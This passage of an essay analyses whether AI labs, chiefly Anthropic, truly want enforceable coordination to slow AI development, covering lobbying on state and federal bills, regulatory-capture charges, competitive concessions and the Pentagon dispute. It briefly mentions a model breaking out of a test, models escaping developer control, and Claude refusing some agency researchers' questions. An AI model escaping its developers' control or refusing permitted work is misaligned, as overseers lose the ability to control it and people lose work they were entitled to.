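No single row clearly distinguishes all three views. A lab that keeps going after a rival pauses could be a branding lab or a careful builder. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether the lab discloses its failures or slows down when far ahead.

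### What fits every account

A lab's support for regulation is the easiest of its actions to misread. The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his argument to technology companies, which have strong incentives to favour rules they are best placed to satisfy. It adds that this doesn't make all regulation futile or malign.

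Even by supporting a pause, a leading lab may give up little. Mises Wire, an outlet hostile to regulation, points out that Anthropic called for a government-mediated pause while it was in the lead, but concedes that this is "not necessarily completely cynical". According to Amodei, one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. So all three kinds of lab might support a shared slowdown, though a careful builder would want it to stop short of a halt.

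The details of a law are more informative. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the accusation by saying that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". A lab trying to keep out newcomers would have little reason to exempt them. But this is only modest evidence of good faith, because a leading lab's most dangerous competitors are other large companies.

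Safety practices that attract staff and customers don't distinguish the accounts either. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on such practices giving a lab a competitive advantage, so a lab that uses safety as branding would adopt them too. If rivals then publish similar safety frameworks, they may be copying the lab, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity.

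### What tells the accounts apart

A reciprocal pledge is informative if breaking it would have serious consequences for the lab. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a technology race in which players can agree to act safely, and the agreement holds only if everyone accepts it. Anyone may refuse and take risks without punishment, but the other player or an outside institution may punish a player who accepts and then cheats. A branding lab in this race could refuse openly, or sign and cheat if it expected a light punishment.

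The views also differ on which terms a lab would accept for a shared limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A limit that ignored this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line than they are. Pachocki's wording allows for other measurements, so the labs could correct for the difference. A branding lab would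 insist on the measure that stopped its rivals first, whereas an assurance lab would accept a fairer one even if it had to stop sooner.

Slowing down when far ahead is a useful test because a lab in that position can't blame a rival that is about to overtake it. As a rough yardstick, one plan in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) has a leading company use a lead of two to nine months for alignment work. A lab that was six months ahead and did no extra safety work in that time would look like a branding lab. But the size of a lead is hard to judge, even for the leader.

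Relaxing rules under pressure is weaker evidence about a lab's character than critics may think. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. The experiment was a game, whereas a company has a board and lawyers to slow it down. But if people with no safety brand to protect behave this way, a lab that loosens a rule when it falls behind may have adopted it sincerely. The experiment also suggests that some players respond to an opponent's caution by being cautious themselves, as an assurance lab should when a rival pauses.

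Disclosures are harder to judge, because some that seem damaging are also good advertising. A lab that says its new model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying that the model is very capable. Admitting that the lab missed a security goal, or that its model broke out of a test, has much less promotional value. An admission of danger is also more impressive under a rule like Anthropic's old one, which could have forced a pause, than under a rule that attaches no consequences to it.

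### Adding up a mixed record

Most labs will do some things that fit the assurance account and some that fit the branding account. Bayes' rule shows how to combine these observations. We start with the odds that a lab is an assurance lab rather than a branding lab, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each observation. This ratio is the chance that an assurance lab would act as observed, divided by the chance that a branding lab would. A ratio above 1 favours the assurance account.

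Here is an example with invented chances, starting from even odds, or 1.

| Observation | Branding lab | Assurance lab | Careful builder | Ratio, assurance to branding | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for outside inspectors | 40% | 70% | 60% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Relaxes a rule when a rival closes in | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Supports a new safety law | 50% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.05 |

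*1 × 1.75 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.05*

Odds of 1.05 mean a 51 per cent chance that the lab is an assurance lab, so the observer has learned almost nothing from three observations. Including the careful builder doesn't help. If each account starts at one third, they finish at about 31 per cent for branding, 33 for assurance and 35 for careful building.

One observation that is much more likely under one account than another can outweigh several like these. Suppose every serious rival stops, inspectors confirm it, and the lab keeps training. If an assurance lab would do this 5 per cent of the time and a branding lab 90 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1/18, and the chance that it is an assurance lab rather than a branding lab falls from 51 to about 6 per cent. The lab could still be a careful builder. This test is possible only if the rivals stop.

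The multiplication also assumes that the observations are independent once we know what kind of lab it is. Observations of one company rarely are, because the same few executives make most of its decisions under the same pressures. A lab preparing to sell shares might hire inspectors, publish a risk report and endorse a law in the same month, all to reassure investors. If each has a ratio of 1.75 and an observer treats them as independent, the odds that the lab is an assurance lab rise from 1 to about 5.4, a probability of 84 per cent. If all three follow from a single decision, the observer should count them once, which gives 64 per cent. The observer should also count several broken promises once if they follow from one change of policy.

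Observers also choose which events to count. Suppose there are ten independent events, five with a ratio of 1.5 and five with a ratio of 2/3, so that together they cancel out. A defender who counts only the favourable ones will be 88 per cent confident that the lab is sincere, and a critic who counts only the others will be 12 per cent confident, although both have judged each event correctly. The lab also influences the selection, because it decides which of its sacrifices to publicise, and the public may never learn about a safety test that it quietly shortened.

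An observer can reduce this problem by deciding what to look for before examining the record. They should then consider every known case in which safety conflicted with the lab's commercial interest, including those where the lab could have slowed down and didn't.

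## Does the labs' lobbying match their call for coordination?

A company that believes only shared rules can slow the race should want a law that binds it as well as its rivals. A law is also the safest way for American labs to stop together, because it avoids the antitrust problem. A lab's lobbying is therefore better evidence of whether it wants coordination than its essays are, as long as we look at what it asked lawmakers to change and whether the bill could have made anyone stop.

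### State bills

California came close to a compulsory pause in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

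Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024, offering to support SB 1047 if he amended it. It wanted him to drop the proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had happened. He accepted many of the changes, and the final text let the state seek penalties only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the risks from frontier models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

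Anthropic was the most favourable of the three labs. But its own policy at the time required it to pause before a danger had caused any harm, and it asked the state to wait longer than that before punishing other developers.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required disclosure but gave the state no power to stop a model. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, after lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits.

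New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would remove the ban and bring the law closer to California's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

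None of the three can force a pause. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found in state legislation up to June 2026, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A lab could support the laws that passed without changing its practices much.

Amodei says Anthropic chose transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He argues that disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later, and adds that such measures "felt like all that was possible". This argument is reasonable, but it is in some tension with the first RSP, in which Anthropic had been confident enough to write detailed rules for itself.

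California returned to outside audits with new laws in September 2026. An audit can't stop a model unless somebody has the power to act on the result, but it gives rivals some of the reassurance they would need before slowing down together. A month later, Anthropic's own federal proposal threatened state laws on outside audits.

### Who gets to make the rules

Federal law can override state laws on the same matter, a power called preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the Trump administration to support preemption for AI. House Republicans then passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

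Amodei had campaigned against the ban. In a passage of his November 2026 essay that Zvi reprints, he objects that it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal one. We would expect this from a lab that wanted shared rules. OpenAI and Google may also have wanted one national standard, but Congress had none to offer in 2025, so preemption would mostly have meant fewer rules.

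By 2026 the bills in Congress offered something in exchange for preempting state laws. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft in June that would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. He became one of the critics who followed Anthropic's lobbying most closely.

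By October Trahan and Obernolte were leading the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop the deployment of risky models and would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics came to use the act as the standard for judging Anthropic's proposals.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026, the same month it called for a global way to pause. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government could "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties that were based on their worldwide revenue and rose with each violation. Developers would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports.

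The rules would cover a model only if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a law at least as strong as this framework. States could still regulate everything else, including child safety and consumer protection.

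This went well beyond transparency. Amodei compared it to aviation, where a regulator can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. But the proposal covered deployment and did not mention training, even though one of the four dangers the framework is meant to address is automated AI research, which happens inside the labs. Amodei accepted that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" require harsher measures, like those governments apply to nuclear materials.

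So in June Anthropic was asking the world for a way to pause training while asking Congress for a power that stopped at release.

### The October draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

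Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident the labs have disclosed has done damage on this scale. The power could still be useful, because the test concerns what a model might do next. But officials would have to prove that a disaster was close, which nobody can do in the grey zone Karnofsky describes. The old RSP dealt with this problem by making the developer show that its model was safe, whereas the draft put the burden of proof on the government.

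Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He thinks the draft reads as though Anthropic's business interests had won.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved. In June, according to CNA, the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Officials made that decision in a hurried series of phone calls, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting. Any company would want protection from that, and there is a good public argument for it too, since a government that can shut down a lab that way can also punish one it dislikes. But a court could review the decisions of several agencies, so barring all but one of them from acting goes well beyond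 what due process requires.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had accepted this only if the federal law was as strong as its own framework. The draft was weaker, because its threshold was an imminent catastrophe rather than a significant risk.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that weekend in a statement partly reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had written the draft because policymakers wanted to see its June ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like, including pacing, because the company was still working out how to turn them into law. He added that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill that put no limits on the states.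 He also said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption section to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

thezvi's answer is that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it will accept. That seems right to me as a general rule of bargaining: a lab that badly wanted strong limits would open with them and let others water them down.

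Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Bullock was calmer at that point, writing on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The comparison with other labs is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, since its draft would still have put binding duties on Anthropic itself.

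### Five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for much more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from federal legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block training and internal use as well as release if the risk is unacceptable.
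3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself. To control the overall pace, an agency would run Amodei's capability checkpoints and block any model that failed one, even if it posed no imminent danger. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he prefers these checkpoints to a cap on computing power.

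A law like this could force a pause at one American lab, or at all of them if none could meet the requirements. It also drops the word "imminent", which weakened the October draft most. Lotz reports that Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening the companies' legal liability for harm.

The proposal would bind Anthropic but not China, whereas the pause Anthropic described in June depended on developers in every country. So Amodei accepts that American labs can slow down somewhat before China agrees to anything, as long as export controls and better security keep China behind. He does not extend this to a full stop.

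Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would do what the labs' critics ask for by pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules and permanently banning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

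| Rule | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop training? | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as amended (2024) | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Until the developer had a safety plan and a means of shutdown | Cautiously favourable |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 (2025–26) | No | No | Supported |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | No, and states couldn't have done so either | No | Opposed |
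| June 2026 framework | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophe | No | Wrote it |
| October 2026 draft | Through a judge, for an imminent disaster | Not clearly | Wrote it, then promised changes |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | No | Signed |
| Five principles (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Proposed them |

Anthropic's requests have become stronger over time, except in the October draft. That draft is the only one of its 2026 proposals that the company is known to have put to Congress as a bill.

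### OpenAI, Google and the White House

OpenAI's stated position also moved a long way. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. It could say it was consistent, because it argued in 2024 that regulation should be federal. But a call for national rules commits a lab to little until there is a bill, and a lab that wants to avoid state laws can make such a call as easily as one that wants everybody to slow down.

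Google has said less about legislation. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would eventually keep models that failed its tests out of the American market, which is stricter than anything in the state laws that passed. How strict such a scheme would be depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal that required testing before release. Under that proposal, the government's testers could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so a short-staffed agency would hardly slow developers down.

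Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it for encouraging steps like his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it can't give a lab much confidence that its rivals will hold back. Two months later, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector would be enough to endanger the public.

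### Where the money went

Political donations are harder to disown than essays. Anthropic gave $20 million on 12 February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want safeguards on AI, and withdrew its promise to pause twelve days later.

There was more money on the other side. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman was spending his own money, so the committee doesn't speak for OpenAI, but it is awkward for OpenAI to welcome the act while its president helps fund a campaign against Bores.

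Anthropic's gift is some of the best evidence that it wants regulation, since the candidates it helps may one day regulate Anthropic. It is less clear what its direct lobbying shows. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 over a year on lobbying in California on policies that favour building data centres. The California sum is tiny for a company of this size, and the extra money spent in Washington could have supported good proposals or bad ones. In June, Amodei promised to put substantial money behind the company's new framework, which led to the October draft bill.

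### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. A year later, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), he objected that the October draft of an AI bill set its threshold for a frontier model so low that it would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups.

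The complaint is about the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to a post reprinted by Hot Air, today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. On computing power alone, the draft would cover models well below the frontier. But the June framework exempts any company below its limits on revenue and research spending, and very few startups have $500 million in AI revenue. Sacks's objection mostly fails if the bill keeps that exemption, but he has a point if Anthropic left it out.

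Others worry about who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei worries a lot about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects the established labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules. Hot Air adds that the people qualified to audit AI companies mostly come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic.

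The last complaint is partly right, and Karnofsky has admitted that it is hard to find reviewers without such ties. The October draft made the problem worse by letting labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the verdict. A lab could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. Cimino has since promised measures against this. The government could also do the testing itself, which Amodei's principles allow. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this might also be faster, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

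Amodei's general reply is that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. A power to block the most capable models would probably affect Anthropic early, since it builds some of them. Such a power would be a poor way to entrench a leading company unless the law also kept rivals from overtaking it.

The October draft supports a different charge of regulatory capture, that the industry gets weak rules rather than rules that keep out competitors. Sacks thought the bill was too burdensome and Hashim thought it was too weak. Both could be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still be unable to stop the dangerous ones.

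### Behind its own logic

In March 2026 GovAI argued that if the race is a collective action problem that only regulation can solve, then by its own reasoning Anthropic must push hard for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short. GovAI acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult.

Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism in its June framework and most of it in its November principles. But publishing an essay commits a company to less than supporting a bill does, and Amodei published his when the prospects for legislation were uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Anthropic could therefore support a strict bill for some time without having to comply with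 it.

Amodei has also backed three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills may be necessary for his plan, but they restrict China and the companies that sell to it, so his support for them is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept limits on itself.

In late November Bullock wrote that he liked the essay, but that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, and the bill contained none of the sensible things Amodei was now asking for. He did not believe the October draft had been a mistake, and he thought Anthropic's record fit a company that wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. That goes too far, because such a company would have had no reason to oppose the 2025 ban on state laws or to help pass SB 53. The narrower criticism, that the federal law Anthropic drafted for itself included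 only a very weak power to stop a model, holds up better.

Amodei has said that passing as much of his five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, though he says he would love to be wrong. He suggests that someone write the federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

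## What have safety-focused labs given up to stay competitive?

Anthropic defended its October draft bill partly by saying that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for one that didn't override state laws. Labs often defend their own conduct in a similar way, arguing that they must give something up to keep their influence. In some of the cases below, a lab openly blamed competition or the need for money to keep up. In others, the lab gave a different reason or none, and critics inferred that competition had caused the change.

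### Staying behind the frontier

Several people who talked to Anthropic in its early days came away believing it would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, understood from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, remembers a more detailed policy, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones and wait for a rival to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

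None of them has produced a written promise. Senior staff reportedly also reassured people in AI safety privately, but *Anthropic AI made the right call*, another forum discussion, notes that nobody has quotes. Anthropic's public statements are weaker. In 2023 it said it must make "every effort" to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also warned in the same passage that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

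The first two versions of Claude fit Branwen's account, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not fit it, because Anthropic presented the model as an advance on the frontier. Anthropic has released several such models since.

The company never announced a change of policy, so it gave no official reason. Some employees later said that staying back had been a priority for a while but never a commitment. Hubinger says that before he joined, he understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Another employee told a critic that the assurance was widespread in 2022. One outsider guesses that the intention was real until ChatGPT made the race "hot" at the end of that year, which would make competition the reason.

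Press reports of Anthropic's 2023 fundraising made the assurance look worse. They described a pitch in which Anthropic said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A defender replied that the pitch and the assurance were compatible, because a company can have the best models without releasing them.

Two investors and a writer remember Amodei giving much the same assurance, so he probably said something like it, though it is less clear whether he meant it as a promise. One early investor thinks the founders could have raised as much money without safety-minded backers, who may have helped mainly with recruitment. But people who joined or defended the company because of the assurance had no firm commitment to hold the company to when the policy changed.

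### A standard that changed before a launch

Anthropic first used its level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Kaplan told Time that, according to the company's modelling, Claude Opus 4 might help someone make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When the journalist Garrison Lovely asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had dropped the promise from that version but did not acknowledge doing so until March 2025, in the notes to the next one. After Lovely's article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for level 4.

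That was true, but the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for level 4 safeguards for Opus 4, but outsiders had no tests set in advance to check this against.

The other change, made eight days before the launch, meant that Level 3 security no longer had to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought this might be a significant reduction. Critics asked how the standard could still stop criminal groups, as it was meant to, if such a group might recruit an insider.

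Anthropic didn't cite competition for either change. The introduction to version 2.2 says that safeguards should be proportional to risk, so that they don't hinder progress unnecessarily. Critics point to the timing. Changing the standard so close to the launch made it impossible for outsiders to find out whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier one. If its security fell short, Anthropic could have told the public and relied on the interim measures that its rules already allowed.

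Defenders reply that Anthropic had at least published a standard and done much of the work to meet it. The safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor conversations for help with weapons, and rewards for outsiders who found ways around them. Around the same time, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its main model. This supports the view that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but doesn't rebut the complaint that the company adjusted its own rules just before they would have applied.

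### Money from the Gulf

Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states can't overpower them. That year, Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia buy a stake in the company.

In a leaked July 2025 message, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He explained that the Gulf had a huge amount of capital and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

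He planned to take the money without giving the investors influence. He admitted that investors who might also fund later rounds would have "some soft power". He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to other demands and "then hold firm if they ask". Critics doubt that a company that will soon need more money can refuse its investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. Nothing public suggests that the fund has gained any say over the company's models.

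Anthropic gave competition as its reason for accepting Gulf money, so outsiders can check whether its policy changes once that reason goes away. The company has been able to raise money from the public since it listed its shares in November 2026. It can't choose who buys its shares on the open market, but it can decide whether to sell large private stakes to authoritarian governments. If Anthropic accepted Gulf money only because it had to, it should now be much more willing to refuse.

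### OpenAI's structure and safety work

OpenAI has made bigger changes to its structure to raise capital. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and couldn't raise that much as a charity.

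In December 2024 OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, arguing that the nonprofit's control legally bound OpenAI to its mission. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and that October it completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board.

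OpenAI replies that its nonprofit still has control and now has a very valuable stake to spend on its mission. The attorneys general also insisted that a safety committee keep the power to halt a release. On paper, this power is stronger than anything Anthropic's trust can do directly, though the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors and didn't stop the release of GPT-6 Astra.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days.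 OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

OpenAI publicly attributed only its structural changes to the need for capital. But its structure also affects its safety work, because shareholders with uncapped returns lose more when a company delays a product.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that the company will sometimes refuse to give way. It didn't object to military work in general, and Claude was already running on classified American systems. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that the military may have used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February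 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the company to remove those limits, and it refused.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the government to bar military contractors from using the company's products in their government work. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) stresses that her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

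On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority held that this doesn't require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this worry reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

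According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a particular contract term, not from its public advocacy. The two courts disagree about whether the government was retaliating for speech, but neither account suggests that Anthropic could have kept the work without giving in.

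On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December, so the second designation remained in force.

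Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could clearly afford the loss, since investors bought its shares eagerly in November. A lab that used safety only as branding might also have seen some advantage in a public fight over surveillance, but it would have had to value the publicity at billions of dollars and accept a continuing legal battle with the government that regulates it.

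Competitors had already loosened their own limits. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, in a post co-written by Hassabis that cited global competition for AI leadership. But by July 2026 OpenAI said its defence contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, limits much like Anthropic's (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two companies' terms may differ in ways that matter a lot to the Pentagon, but if they don't, Anthropic's refusal didn't simply hand the work to a company with no limits.

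The appeals court's ruling could also make it harder for a lab to pause. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send it updates. A lab that kept the right to withdraw a dangerous model from its customers would have at least as much control over that model, so the government might treat a serious promise to withdraw dangerous models as a reason not to buy from that lab.

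### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Anthropic considers AI dangerous but builds it rather than leave it to less careful developers, a choice it calls "a calculated bet". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quotes the passage and asks sarcastically what could be safer than helping the Defense Department kill people.

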